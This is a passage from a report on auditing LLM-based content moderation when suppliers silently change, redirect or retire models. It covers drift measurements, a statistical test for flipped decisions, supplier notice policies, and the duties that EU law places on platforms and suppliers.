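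The tests took place on 14 September 2025, 14 September 2026, and 18 and 19 October 2026. They consisted of 248,400 calls to models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Mistral and Anthropic. By 14 September 2026, only one of the four models from the first round was still available under its old name through the same service. Suppliers had retired two of the others, and the company hosting the third had removed it from the service used for the audit.

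The first experiment repeated the audit on the surviving model, OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14. The table shows some of the nine effects that Facchini measured, expressed as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' average investments divided by the spread of the amounts. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

| Effect on the amount invested | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
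|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French name, compared with white American | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese university, compared with US | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British university, compared with US | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The model still favoured founders from elite universities, but by about €13,000 on average, down from €17,000. The advantage of French names had disappeared. Taken together, the nine effects differed significantly between the two years (p = 0.005). No single effect differed significantly in the stricter analysis, which treats the 36 names rather than the thousands of calls as the independent observations and corrects for multiple comparisons. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the overall pattern changed, but weak evidence about any single effect.

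The wording of the prompts cannot explain the change, because the prompt files from both years are identical. The cause is unknown, but OpenAI may have changed how it served the model or put a different model under the same name. Facchini's software also did not record which model the server reported in 2025, so the only evidence of which model was used that year is the code that requested it.

The second experiment compared the four original models with their successors. Founders from elite universities received more money in all sixteen runs, including the October repeats, so this preference persisted through every change of model. But the overall pattern of effects differed between original and successor in all four pairs. Only OpenAI's two models were tested on the same day. For the other three suppliers, other changes during the year between tests may also have contributed to the differences.

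DeepSeek's older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than other founders and, when it funded them, gave them €30,435 more. In its successor, the gap in funding decisions grew to 33 points, while the gap in amounts fell to €9,403. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have reported that unequal treatment had shrunk, although it had mostly moved to the decision whether to invest.

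An audit result could go out of date within five weeks. The elite effect in Anthropic's claude-fable-5-1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 between September and October, although the requested model name and the name reported by the server stayed the same. Facchini repeated the test only once per model, so the rise may reflect a change at Anthropic or unusually large variation between runs.

The third experiment checked whether the elite effect depended on the pitch. Six models judged six kinds of business, from language learning to second-hand children's clothing. The effect was statistically significant in 33 of the 36 combinations, and all three exceptions came from OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol. Within each of the other models, the size of the effect varied by a factor of 1.6 to 2.7 across pitches. All models received the pitches in the same order, so some of this variation may reflect when each pitch was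 tested.

### Evidence anchoring

Facchini explains these results with a theory of evidence anchoring. How long evidence from an audit lasts depends on whether the property belongs to one model or to a whole class of models, and on who controls changes to the model. The preference for elite universities seems to belong to the class, perhaps because the models learned from similar data. The supplier controls the changes. In this situation, the theory makes four claims:

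1. The property persists when the supplier changes the model.
2. The evidence expires anyway, because it describes the size and form of the property in one particular model.
3. Neither the organisation using the model nor the regulator can see from the evidence or from the model's answers when this happens.
4. The organisation therefore has to account for a model it does not control, with evidence about a model that may no longer be in use.

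An auditor can test a property across a supplier's successive models to learn about them as a class. Alternatively, the organisation can regain control over model changes if the supplier offers stable versions, gives advance notice and identifies the model in its answers. An organisation that hosts an open-weight model itself already has this control.

The experiments support the theory less firmly than their size suggests. Facchini formulated it after collecting the data from the first two, so they show that it fits those data but do not test it independently. Only the third tested a prediction fixed in advance. All three also cover only one situation, in which many models share a property and their suppliers control the changes, so the theory's other combinations remain untested.

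### What carries over to moderation

Platforms rent models from the same suppliers, often under the same names, so the same mechanism applies to moderation. A September 2026 moderation audit of gemini-3.7-flash described a different model from the one offered under that name in late October. The DeepSeek result also has a close parallel. If a new model removes fewer posts in a dialect but demotes more of them in the feed, an auditor who counts only removals will find an improvement that users do not experience.

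Facchini's figures for the size and speed of the changes do not apply directly to content moderation. A model has far more freedom when choosing an amount of money than when applying a written rule on slurs, so a detailed policy may keep decisions more stable. But moderation uses cut-offs, and a small shift in scores can reverse many decisions if the scores cluster around a cut-off such as 0.95. The figures do not show which effect is stronger.

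Auditing a whole class of models also looks less promising in moderation. In Wang and Song's test of four current models, one missed hateful sentences about women far more often than the same sentences about other groups, while another missed hardly any, so that flaw was specific to particular models. But all four wrongly treated abuse of individuals as hate speech in the same sentences, which suggests that the class tends to make this error. An auditor has to test several models to find out whether each fault is specific to some models or common to the class.

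### Drift in moderation tools and chatbots

Moderation tools were drifting before platforms used large language models. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) took about 99,000 short texts that other researchers had scored for toxicity with Perspective API by September 2020 and rescored them with the same service in February 2023. The number of texts rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%, although the paper gives it as 49%.

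The scores of the longer passages from which these texts came fell even more sharply at the top of the scale. The dataset originally held 25,000 passages with scores of at least 0.75, but only 5,228 of them still scored that high in 2023. A platform that removed everything at or above that cut-off would have removed almost five times as many of these passages in 2020 as in 2023. Part of the drop comes from how the dataset's makers chose the passages. They picked ones that the old version scored highly, and a passage that owed its high score partly to a quirk of that version will tend to score lower in any other.

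The changes also altered comparisons between language models. HELM, a public benchmark, used Perspective to rank 37 models by the toxicity of their output. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same stored texts when the benchmark was about six months old, and 24 places in the ranking changed. One OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that the Perspective API offered no pinned versions and no list of changes. They accept that retraining was justified, since slurs and coded language evolve and a tool frozen in 2017 would have missed much of what came later, but they object that users could not find out when it happened. Ahead of the service's closure, they have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. A platform can run some of these texts through its replacement for Perspective and see where the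 results differ, even after the service has closed.

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) presents AI Watchman, a system built to catch such changes as they occur. It covers 421 social issues, from gun policy to freedom of speech in China, using fixed versions of 3,121 Wikipedia pages. In the summer of 2025, it sent the pages to OpenAI's moderation service every week. About every two weeks, it also asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chatbot to repeat each page and counted the refusals. The chatbot results concern refusals to repeat a text rather than moderation decisions about users' posts.

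The moderation service flagged 2.4% of the pages, and Dai and colleagues report that it stayed constant between OpenAI's public updates. The chatbots' refusal rates changed between updates. From 18 August to 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5 showed no such increase. In the week of 2 September, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from 0% to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% soon afterwards, although OpenAI had announced no change of policy on abortion.

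Each topic has at most ten pages, so one or two pages can change these percentages a lot. The rise on abortion in GPT-5 came from two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". To rule out chance, Dai and colleagues sent several pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and "Abortion" 88 times, but never refused an unrelated page on skilled workers. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had never refused that page in the regular rounds.

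The reruns make it very unlikely that the September refusals were accidents. The size of the change is unknown, because nobody had run the same pages 100 times in July, and a page that a model refuses three times out of four will sometimes pass a single test. Dai and colleagues also changed their method on 15 August, when they began shortening and resubmitting texts that a chatbot had refused as too long. Both rises came after that date, but a comparison of July with September would partly measure the new procedure. An auditor therefore needs a dated record of changes to the test as well as to the system.

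If a platform moderates with a general chatbot model and the model refuses to discuss a post about abortion, the platform's software receives no label. The software may then remove the post as a precaution, leave it up or send it to a human reviewer. A change in what the supplier's model refuses can therefore change how the platform treats a political subject.

### The same model through another interface

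Even on the day it takes place, an audit can also fail to describe the system in use if the auditor and the platform access the model in different ways. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, in *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, ran the open-weight model DeepSeek V3 on their own servers and also called it through DeepSeek's interface. They asked it sensitive questions in 13 languages and looked for what they call soft moderation, such as evasive answers or heavy disclaimers.

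The model moderated its answers in this way 26.8% of the time through DeepSeek's interface and 23.2% of the time on the researchers' servers. The paper's abstract reverses the direction of this difference. Outright refusals were almost equally common, at 3.5% through the interface and 4% on the researchers' servers. The gap in moderation was much wider on questions about religion in China, where the model moderated 41.4% of its answers through the interface and about 24% locally.

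DeepSeek may add its own filters or instructions to the service. The researchers left each system at its default settings, so differences in those settings could also explain part of the gap. In either case, a platform that tests a downloaded copy and then uses the supplier's interface has not tested the system it runs.

Testing a model through the chat window on its supplier's website can also mislead an auditor, because a platform using the programming interface may get different answers. In October 2025, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues sent 100 statements to Gemini and ChatGPT through both (*Dual Standards*, 2026). An automated judge rated 18% of both chatbots' website answers as moderated, compared with 9% of Gemini's and 13% of ChatGPT's answers through the programming interface. The exact figures deserve little weight, because the judge agreed only slightly with human annotators about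 moderation.

### A test for change

A platform or auditor can detect changed decisions without knowing what the supplier did:

1. Choose a reference set, a fixed collection of labelled posts. It should include the surrounding conversations and enough posts from each important language, group and policy.
2. Run the set twice through the complete old system, with the same settings, and store every result. The posts on which the two runs differ give the level of noise.
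3. Run the set through the new system by the same route.
4. Pair the old and new decisions on each post. Count the posts that the new system removes and the old one left up (b), and those that it leaves up and the old one removed (c).
5. Calculate the share of decisions that flipped, (b + c) ÷ all posts, and compare it with the noise.
6. Calculate McNemar's statistic, (b − c)² ÷ (b + c), to find out whether the system has become stricter or more lenient.
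7. Have people judge the flipped posts without telling them which version made which decision.

Suppose the set contains 2,000 posts and the two runs of the old system differ on 20 of them, or 1% (the figures are invented). The new system removes 60 posts that the old one left up and leaves up 30 that the old one removed. The share of flipped decisions is 90 ÷ 2,000 = 4.5%, far above the noise. McNemar's statistic is:

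(60 − 30)² ÷ (60 + 30) = 900 ÷ 90 = 10

If the two versions were equally strict, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 0.2% of the time, so the new version is almost certainly stricter on posts like these.

McNemar's statistic needs to be read alongside the share of flipped decisions, because it misses changes that cancel out. If the new system had newly removed 45 posts and newly left up another 45, the statistic would be zero, although just as many users would have received a different decision. The set also needs enough posts from each group for at least six to flip. If only five posts in a dialect flip, the result cannot be significant at the usual 5% level, even if all five flip in the same direction.

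The platform has to complete the second step before the model changes, because after an unannounced update it can no longer run the old version and has only the stored results for comparison. It should therefore run the set twice on the day of an audit, when it knows which system the auditor examined.

Overall accuracy can stay the same even when individual decisions change. When a decision can only be "remove" or "leave up", every changed decision either corrects a mistake or creates one. Suppose 400 of the 2,000 posts break the rules. Of the 60 newly removed posts, 35 break the rules and 25 are permitted. Of the 30 newly left up, 20 break the rules and 10 are permitted. The new version has then corrected 45 mistakes (35 + 10) and made 45 new ones (25 + 20).

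| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Violations removed | 350 | 365 |
| Permitted posts removed | 50 | 65 |
| Violations left up | 50 | 35 |
| Permitted posts left up | 1,550 | 1,535 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Precision | 87.5% | 84.9% |
| Recall | 87.5% | 91.3% |

A platform that monitored only accuracy would see no change, even though wrongful removals had risen by 30%. Precision and recall would show the shift, but they may not show whose posts are affected. If 20 of the 25 permitted posts that the new version removes quote a slur to condemn it, the update has in effect abolished an exception in the policy. The reviewers in the last step would notice this by reading 90 posts.

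The 4.5% applies to the reference set, in which one post in five is a violation. On an ordinary feed, where most posts are plainly harmless, a smaller share of decisions would flip. The auditor has to weight the posts to estimate that share, as when measuring recall.

### Yearly audits, continuous tests and re-audit triggers

A fixed yearly audit, such as the one the DSA requires, gives everyone a date to plan for and lets the auditor check things that no automatic test covers, such as whether complaints reach a person. But a supplier can change a model the day after the audit. If changes are equally likely at any time of the year, they affect users for six months on average before the next audit.

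Continuous testing shortens this delay. Kath and colleagues treat auditing as a permanent stage of moderation, in which the operator keeps stress-testing the system and reviewing past decisions. According to *Evaluation Blindness*, monitoring error rates does not catch a silent update, and operators typically take between a day and several weeks to notice one. A changed model still answers every request, so the platform has to watch the distribution of its outputs, such as the daily share of posts given each label. That share also changes when users post about different things, but running a reference set shows whether the system itself has changed.

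The computing cost of each run is modest. Suppliers charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. If the policy, the post and its context come to 7,000 tokens, a run of 2,000 posts uses 14 million. At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, one run costs $28 and daily runs cost about $10,000 a year. Weekly runs of a separate set in each of the 24 official EU languages would cost about $35,000 a year. Dai and colleagues put the fees for running AI Watchman weekly at $11,180 to $14,300 a year, and warn that enough repetitions to measure random variation could raise this a hundredfold. A bill that size would be small for a very large platform but a serious obstacle for a university or a campaign group. Labelling the posts and judging the flips costs more than the computing because people have to do it.

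Frequent tests also cause false alarms. A platform that tests daily at the usual 5% significance level will get about 18 false alarms a year even if nothing changes. At 0.1%, it will get about one every three years but miss more small changes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes the same trade-off between false alarms, missed changes and cost. A sensible compromise is for the platform to repeat the test immediately after an alarm and call in reviewers only if the second run confirms the change.

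A re-audit trigger is an event that obliges the platform to test or audit again. Facchini proposes three: a notice that the supplier will retire a model, an announced redirection, and a change in the fingerprint. The fingerprint is a code that some suppliers return with each answer to identify their server configuration. In moderation, the platform's own changes to the policy, prompt, thresholds or routing should also count. So should an alarm from the continuous test, because without it the platform would react to the supplier's changes only when the supplier chose to announce them.

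| Approach | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly audit | Faults in any part of the system, including notices and complaints | Changes after the audit, until the next one | Auditors and human reviewers |
| Continuous test | Changed decisions on posts like those in the reference set, announced or not | New kinds of abuse; faults in human review | Labelling and updating the set |
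| Re-audit triggers | Known changes, ideally before they affect users | Silent changes, unless a test detects them | Depends on how often the system changes |

A full audit after every trigger would be impractical, because a platform may edit its prompts several times a week. The response can instead depend on the result:

- After any change, the platform runs the reference set.
- If more decisions flip than the noise explains, people judge the flipped posts before the new version goes live, or as soon as possible if the supplier has already changed the model.
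- If wrongful removals or missed violations exceed a limit agreed in advance, overall or for any group or language, an outside auditor examines the affected part of the system again.
- If the platform replaces the model, the auditor measures its error rates afresh, even if few decisions flip, because the reference set may not contain the new model's particular weaknesses.

A platform should always compare a new version with the one the auditor examined. If ten successive edits each flip 0.5% of decisions, each edit stays within the noise, but together they may flip up to 5%. A platform that compares each version only with the previous one will never detect the cumulative change.

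These rules also leave users exposed to abuse while a platform tests an urgent change, such as a supplier's fix for a serious fault or an update to catch a new slur that has spread within hours. An exception for urgent changes is reasonable if the platform records the reason and runs the test within a few days.

### When the reference set becomes known

A reference set loses its value once the people who build the system can tune the system to the posts in the set. A supplier might train its model on them. The platform's engineers can unintentionally have the same effect by rewriting a prompt until the set produces no more alarms. The prompt then fits those 2,000 posts, but decisions on other posts may have become worse. A dishonest operator could also recognise posts that arrive in the same order every night and send them to a better model.

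The auditor can keep part of the test set secret and replace some of it regularly. For example, the auditor might keep 1,500 posts fixed for comparison over time and draw another 500 of the same kinds from recent traffic every three months. If the system is right about 98% of the fixed posts but only 93% of the fresh ones, somebody has probably tuned it to the known posts, or language on the platform has changed. To find out which, the auditor can add old posts that the platform has never seen in a test. If the system does badly on those too, changes in language are not the cause.

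Test posts are harder to keep secret when the model belongs to a supplier, because every test sends them to the supplier's servers. They are difficult to single out if they are mixed with ordinary traffic in random order and at varying times. The test copies should pass through the normal moderation chain without appearing in anyone's feed.

New posts also make results harder to compare over time. If the auditor replaced all 2,000 posts at once and the error rate rose, nobody could tell whether the system had become worse or the posts harder. The auditor should therefore run the outgoing and incoming posts through the same version of the system once, on the same day. For public benchmarks, Pozzobon and colleagues instead recommend rescoring a fixed control set whenever a new model joins the ranking, and rescoring all the earlier models if the control set's scores have changed.

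## Who is responsible when another company supplies the model

A platform can keep full records, test its system every night and still find that a supplier has changed the model since the last audit. Facchini argues that this undermines accountability itself. Bovens's definition, Facchini points out, assumes that the actor who explains a system also decides when and how it changes. Applied to moderation, the argument runs:

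1. Whoever must account for a moderation system has to control changes to it.
2. A platform that uses a supplier's model does not control changes to that model.
3. The platform's account of its system can therefore fail through no fault of its own.

### Does accountability require control?

A platform can be responsible for noticing changes it does not control. It does not control its users' slang, for example, but people would still fault it for failing to notice a new slur for a year. If the supplier announces each change to the model and identifies the new version in the model's answers, the platform can correctly explain a change it could not prevent.

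Explaining a fault is of little use if the platform can't respond to it, but responding doesn't require control of the model. The platform can limit the harm by raising a threshold, sending the affected posts to human reviewers or switching the model off. It must still learn of changes early enough to test them and have a way to respond.

### Can the platform switch, pin or self-host?

A platform that switches suppliers still depends on a supplier's discretion, because every contract that Facchini examined lets the supplier change or discontinue the service. This weakens the usual reply to the second premise, which is that the platform chose its supplier and can choose another.

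A platform can also lose its fine-tuning work when a supplier retires a model. OpenAI retires fine-tuned models together with the models they are based on, so a moderation model that a platform fine-tuned from GPT-4.1 will stop working on 14 January 2027. From 6 January, customers cannot start new fine-tuning jobs on OpenAI's self-service platform, so the moderation platform would have to put its policy into a prompt or repeat the training elsewhere.

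Even when a platform pins a model version, the supplier still controls the filters and servers, and it can also remove settings. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the version of its interface dated 21 October 2026 rejects any request that sets the temperature, and its newer models already rejected unusual values. A platform that used a temperature of zero to make decisions more repeatable loses that option when it upgrades.

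Self-hosting an open-weight model is the best way to keep control of it. Renting one from a hosting company gives less control. On 19 September 2025, the German cloud company IONOS announced that it would withdraw the open-weight model Mixtral-8x7B on 22 September (*Deprecation of Mixtral-8x7B on AI Model Hub*, 2025). The weights remained available, but customers without suitable servers had three days to find another host or move to another model.

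Depending on a supplier is largely a choice for a company of Meta's size, but less so for a small forum. When Google announced the end of Perspective API, staff at Discourse, which makes forum software, recommended that forums using the API move to general language models through a Discourse plugin. A volunteer-run forum can follow that advice in an afternoon, but it may have nobody who could run a large model without a supplier.

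### Fault and responsibility towards users

A platform is not at fault when its supplier changes the model without announcing it, but it may be at fault if it fails to notice the change for two months or has no other model ready. The argument that the platform is not at fault therefore holds for the first hours or days after a change and weakens with time.

The platform should be responsible to its users even when it is not at fault. A user whose post disappears has no contract with the model supplier and usually doesn't know who the supplier is. If the platform could refer complaints to the supplier, the user would be dealing with a company that cannot restore the post. The platform can correct the decision first and argue with the supplier about the cost afterwards.

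Small platforms have to accept whatever terms a supplier offers, but they are still responsible for letting a model remove posts without human review, because they made that decision and can reverse it for the kinds of post where mistakes do the most harm. Facchini similarly holds the supplier responsible for the model and its name, and the organisation using it responsible for relying on an audit result that was valid only for a certain date.

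### What suppliers promise

Facchini studied what suppliers commit to by collecting 43 passages from the public documentation, policies and terms of OpenAI, Google, Mistral, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Together AI, which hosts other developers' models. Facchini sorted the passages by subject, such as notice periods, the meaning of a model name and contractual rights. One person did the sorting with a language model's help. Large customers may have private contracts with better terms than the public ones.

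Suppliers' documentation stated notice periods for generally available models that ranged from none to six months, but a supplier can edit its documentation at any time. No contract guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same or that the supplier would announce changes.

The table combines Facchini's findings with information from the suppliers' current pages, including Mistral's *Model lifecycle policy* and the change logs of Mistral and Google. DeepSeek has no row because Facchini used its models through Together AI.

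| Supplier | Stated minimum notice before retirement | Recent practice | Rights reserved in the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months; 3 for specialised variants; as little as 2 weeks for previews | 6 months for GPT-5 and o3; 3 months for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o | May update its services; customers may leave if this materially reduces functionality |
| Google | None for stable versions; 2 weeks for previews | 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash; Gemini 3.7 Flash redirected on the day the change log recorded its deprecation | May discontinue any interface at any time without liability |
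| Mistral | 6 months; 1 month for previews and other companies' models | 3 months for Mistral Large 2411 | Must give "reasonable" notice of discontinuation, with no number of days |
| Anthropic | 60 days | 60 or 61 days for the last three retirements | May end the contract on 30 days' notice |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks; 3 days for redirections | DeepSeek V3.1 removed from the shared service, with only the removal date published | No guarantee of stability unless an order form provides one |

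Facchini could compare the promised notice with the actual notice in two cases, and in both, customers received three months instead of six. OpenAI's current page confirms this for GPT-4.1. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason. The same page lists the full six months for several other models, so the shorter notice was an exception.

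The evidence against Mistral in this comparison is weaker because Facchini read the policy in October 2026, eight months after Mistral gave the notice, and the promise may have changed in between. In a more striking case, Mistral's *Changelog* listed OCR 4.0, a model that reads text in images, as deprecated on 29 September 2026 and due to retire the next day, although the shortest notice in Mistral's policy is one month. Mistral may have told customers earlier in another way.

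A supplier can weaken its documented promises, as Anthropic has done with model retirements. An older version of *Model Deprecations*, whose latest entry dates from September 2024, promised at least six months' notice for most models and guaranteed their availability for at least a year from launch. Retirements announced in January and June 2025 still came with about six months' notice, but in August 2025 users of Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 76 days. The current page promises 60 days and lists earliest retirement dates for active models, usually a year after release, but labels these dates "tentative".

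Facchini reports that only Anthropic promises without restrictions that its pinned versions will stay the same, although that promise excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings. Mistral now makes a similar promise in its policy, which rules out "silent updates" to generally available models, but it warns that customers who use an alias may still get them.

The company that sells access to a model may set different terms from the company that developed it. In 2025, Microsoft promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring the OpenAI models on its cloud, compared with six months from OpenAI itself. Amazon's Bedrock service sets its own retirement dates for Anthropic's models. DigitalOcean, another cloud company, may adjust its notice periods to fit the developer's schedule. A platform therefore needs to check the terms of both the company it pays and the developer.

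What happens on the retirement date also varies. Google redirected requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to a newer model, but its cloud service typically returns an error when a customer requests a retired model. The error is better for an auditor because it is hard to overlook, but it leaves the platform's posts without labels until somebody changes the model name.

### Dedicated moderation services

Some suppliers offer models built only for moderation. These are cheaper and simpler to use than general language models, but they give the platform even less control over policy because the supplier defines the categories.

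OpenAI offers its moderation service for free and plans to "continuously upgrade" the model behind it. It warns that policies based on the service's scores may need recalibration. If a platform removes posts that score above 0.90 and an upgrade raises the score of a typical insult from 0.88 to 0.92, the platform will start removing such insults without having changed its own rule.

OpenAI's moderation service accepts both the alias "omni-moderation-latest" and the dated name "omni-moderation-2024-09-26", according to its technical reference, *Moderations*. Hartmann and colleagues are therefore not quite right to criticise OpenAI for offering the service only under the alias. A platform should use the dated name, though OpenAI does not say whether that version is exempt from the continuous upgrades.

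A change of model can also change the policy categories. Mistral has deprecated its 2024 moderation model in favour of one released in March 2026, which splits the old "dangerous and criminal content" category into two. A platform that removed posts scoring above 0.8 in the old category now needs two cut-offs. It has to test both on labelled posts because it can't calculate them from the old one.

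Google is closing Perspective API. At its peak, according to Hartmann and colleagues, the service handled 500 million requests a day, and publishers such as the New York Times built it into their comment systems. Google announced the closure well ahead, so customers had time to prepare. Hartmann and colleagues ask Google to release the model versions and annotation guidelines, or to hand the project to a group that can maintain it, so that outsiders can still study the service after it closes. Meta set a precedent in 2022 when it transferred its testing platform Dynabench to the non-profit MLCommons instead of closing it.

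Chance and Chang compared models that customers could switch to and found that whether the supplier publishes the model's policy was more informative than whether the model is dedicated to moderation. The systems with the most transparent policies were also the easiest to adjust.

### What the law requires of each company

The DSA's moderation duties fall on the platform, whether it built the model or rents it. A company that only supplies the model does not host the users' posts and has none of these duties towards those users.

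Very large platforms must also assess risks before they introduce a function that is likely to have a critical impact on those risks. A platform can do this before it switches suppliers, but not if its supplier changes the model and the platform only learns of it afterwards.

For the yearly audit, Article 5 of the European Commission's delegated regulation extends the auditor's access to cover the data, systems and staff of relevant subcontractors. When a contractor holds information, the platform must also help the auditor analyse it and run tests. The recitals give examples, such as the results and training material of outside moderators and the algorithms of companies that supply recommender systems. They do not mention models used for moderation, but the list is not exhaustive, and such a model clearly belongs on it. Auditors may also use documents about "updates and versions of the system",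 and their samples should take account of "internal or external changes" to the service.

Article 5 binds only the platform, so the auditor has no direct claim against a supplier that refuses to disclose when it changed its filters. The platform might argue that it cannot hand over information it does not have. That excuse is weak if the platform knew about the annual audits when it signed the contract, because it could have insisted on access or chosen another supplier. An auditor can reasonably treat a contract without any audit access as a failure to assist. A dated list of changes and confirmation of which version answered each sampled request would usually be enough, and the supplier need not reveal its weights.

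Article 53 of the AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to give documentation to companies that build systems on those models, and to keep it up to date. The documentation must explain the model's capabilities and limitations and include details such as its release date, permitted uses and input formats. Mistral's public page for Mistral Large 3.0, for instance, lists the model's versions, release dates and retirement status, and has a documentation file to download. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses a systemic risk.

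Article 53 does not solve the problem of sudden changes. A supplier can keep its documentation up to date by revising it after a change, and the rules do not expressly require it to mention a new safety filter. A dedicated moderation model that only assigns scores may not count as a general-purpose model. OpenAI's information sheet for developers contains much of the same information as the required documentation, but OpenAI does not say that any law required it to publish the sheet.

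The AI Act is stricter about high-risk systems. Article 72 requires companies that offer these systems to monitor them throughout their lifetime, and Article 25 requires written agreements with suppliers about information and technical access. Neither rule applies to ordinary moderation of users' posts, which is not a high-risk use. Even for high-risk systems, Facchini finds no notice period for changes to the underlying model.

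Neither the DSA nor the AI Act, then, expressly requires a supplier to notify a platform before or after it changes a model. Suppliers have two reasonable objections to such a duty. They adjust their servers so often that customers would ignore the notices, and details of a new filter could help people evade it. Lawmakers could meet the first objection by limiting the duty to changes that reverse more than, say, 0.5% of decisions on the supplier's own test set. They could meet the second by requiring the notice to give only the time of the change and the subjects affected, not how the filter works.

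### Contractual and technical remedies

Until such a duty exists, platforms have to rely on contracts and on the design of their own systems.

| Remedy | What it gives the platform | What remains uncontrolled | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice clause | Time to test a change | Urgent changes and broken promises | Bargaining power, perhaps a higher price |
| Audit clause | Access to the supplier's record of changes | Changes the supplier did not record | Negotiation and the supplier's staff time |
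| Version identifier in every response | Evidence of which version handled each post | Changes made without a new identifier | Little for the platform; the supplier must maintain it |
| Pinned version | The same weights for a limited time | Filters, servers and the retirement date | Delayed improvements |
| Self-hosted open weights | Control over every change and the ability to rerun old cases | Flaws in the model itself | Servers and engineers |
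| Tested fallback | A way to leave a changed model within hours | Changes to the fallback model, unless self-hosted | A second set of tests |
| Audit of a whole model family | Knowledge of flaws that persist across versions | Flaws that appear only in the newest model | Several audits instead of one |

How much notice a platform needs depends on how long its tests take. In the earlier example, a full precision audit in all 24 official EU languages required 2,160 hours of human review, which would take ten reviewers working 35 hours a week just over six weeks. Anthropic's 60 days' notice would then leave less than two and a half weeks to choose a new model, adapt the prompt and correct any faults. Six months would be comfortable, while Together AI's two to three weeks would be enough only for a much smaller test.

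A notice clause should cover changes to filters, default settings and serving software, as well as model retirement. For urgent safety fixes, it can allow the supplier to give notice at the time of the change instead of in advance. The platform should also ask for access to the old version for six months after its replacement, to cover the minimum complaint period. Some suppliers already sell something similar. Databricks hosts models for business customers and, according to its *Generative AI models maintenance policy*, lets them keep a retired model by renting reserved capacity. OpenAI may offer dedicated capacity after a shutdown in some cases.

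Version identifiers take little effort to provide, and some suppliers already use them. When Mistral's moderation filter blocks a request, the response includes the model's name, the cut-off and the score for each category. Since July 2025, Oracle's cloud service has added the retirement date to every response from a deprecated model, as described in Oracle's *Get notified about model retirement dates in OCI Generative AI* (2025). A platform's software can read that date and alert staff, who might miss a notice on a web page. But an identifier helps only if the supplier updates it whenever anything that affects the output changes.

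A platform needs a fallback model even when its supplier behaves well. According to Facchini, Anthropic's Fable line was unavailable from 12 June to 1 July 2026, and no notice clause would have kept it running. To check that the fallback works, the platform can send it a small share of real posts every day and compare its decisions with the main model's. A platform that sends a million posts a day to its main model, at 7,000 tokens each and $2 per million tokens, spends about $5.1 million a year. Sending 1% of those posts to a second model at the same price would add about $51,000, plus the cost of testing that model and adapting the prompt to it.

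Small platforms cannot do all of this, but some precautions take almost no effort. They can request a dated model name, store the model name returned with each answer, and send a post to a human reviewer whenever the model returns no label.

### A safety filter that changes overnight

Suppose a supplier discovers that people are using its model to get advice on suicide methods, and within two hours it switches on a stricter filter. The weights and the model's name stay the same, and the supplier tells nobody. Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 was a similar change, though Anthropic documented it.

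A platform uses this model to moderate a support forum for people recovering from self-harm. The new filter blocks 600 of the forum's posts a day before the model can judge them, so the platform's software receives an error instead of a label. Because an engineer had programmed the software to treat errors as violations, it removes all of these posts and sends notices citing the rule against promoting self-harm. Reviewers later find that nine in ten of the posts were permitted (the figures are invented).

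If the platform runs its reference set every night, it sees the change early on Thursday. By noon, staff have confirmed the fault and switched to the fallback model. By then, the system has removed about 850 posts in 34 hours, about 765 of them wrongly. If the platform instead waits for successful appeals to reveal the problem and needs two weeks, the system removes 8,400 posts, about 7,560 of them wrongly.

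The supplier had a good reason to act without advance notice, but it had no good reason to stay silent afterwards. If it had sent a message at 2 a.m., the platform could have sent the affected posts to human reviewers from the start. However, the supplier has probably broken no duty to the platform unless the contract required such a message.

The platform is at fault for the rule that turned errors into removals, even though it did not cause the filter to change. Such errors are foreseeable. OpenAI's guide, for example, warns developers that moderation results can contain an error instead of scores. The notices were also wrong, because no model or person had found that the posts promoted self-harm. The platform has to restore the permitted posts and correct the stated reasons without waiting for individual complaints.

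The auditor can use the sudden rise in errors in the platform's log to date the filter's change to within a few minutes, but only the supplier can confirm the cause. Article 5 requires the platform to help the auditor get that confirmation. If the supplier refuses, the auditor can still use the platform's records to establish how many posts the software removed and whether the platform restored them.

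Hosting its own model would have prevented this, because the platform would have controlled the filter. The platform would also have been responsible for noticing if the model gave out dangerous advice. Pinning the model version would not have helped, because the weights never changed.

The case is harder if the filter returns a label instead of an error, for example by marking the posts as "self-harm" with a score of 0.99. The software then works as designed, the logs contain no errors and the notices look normal. The platform can detect the change only through the reference set, a rise in removals or users' complaints. A platform that had none of these checks could truthfully tell a court that it knew nothing about the new filter, but it would have to explain why it had no way to find out.

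## Enforcing the duties: regulators, courts and outside scrutiny

Legal rules on moderation can include a duty to disclose, a duty to correct or a sanction. A duty to disclose requires a platform to give specified information to a user, an auditor, a regulator or the public. A duty to correct requires it to change a single decision or the system that made it. A sanction is a penalty that an authority can impose for a breach.

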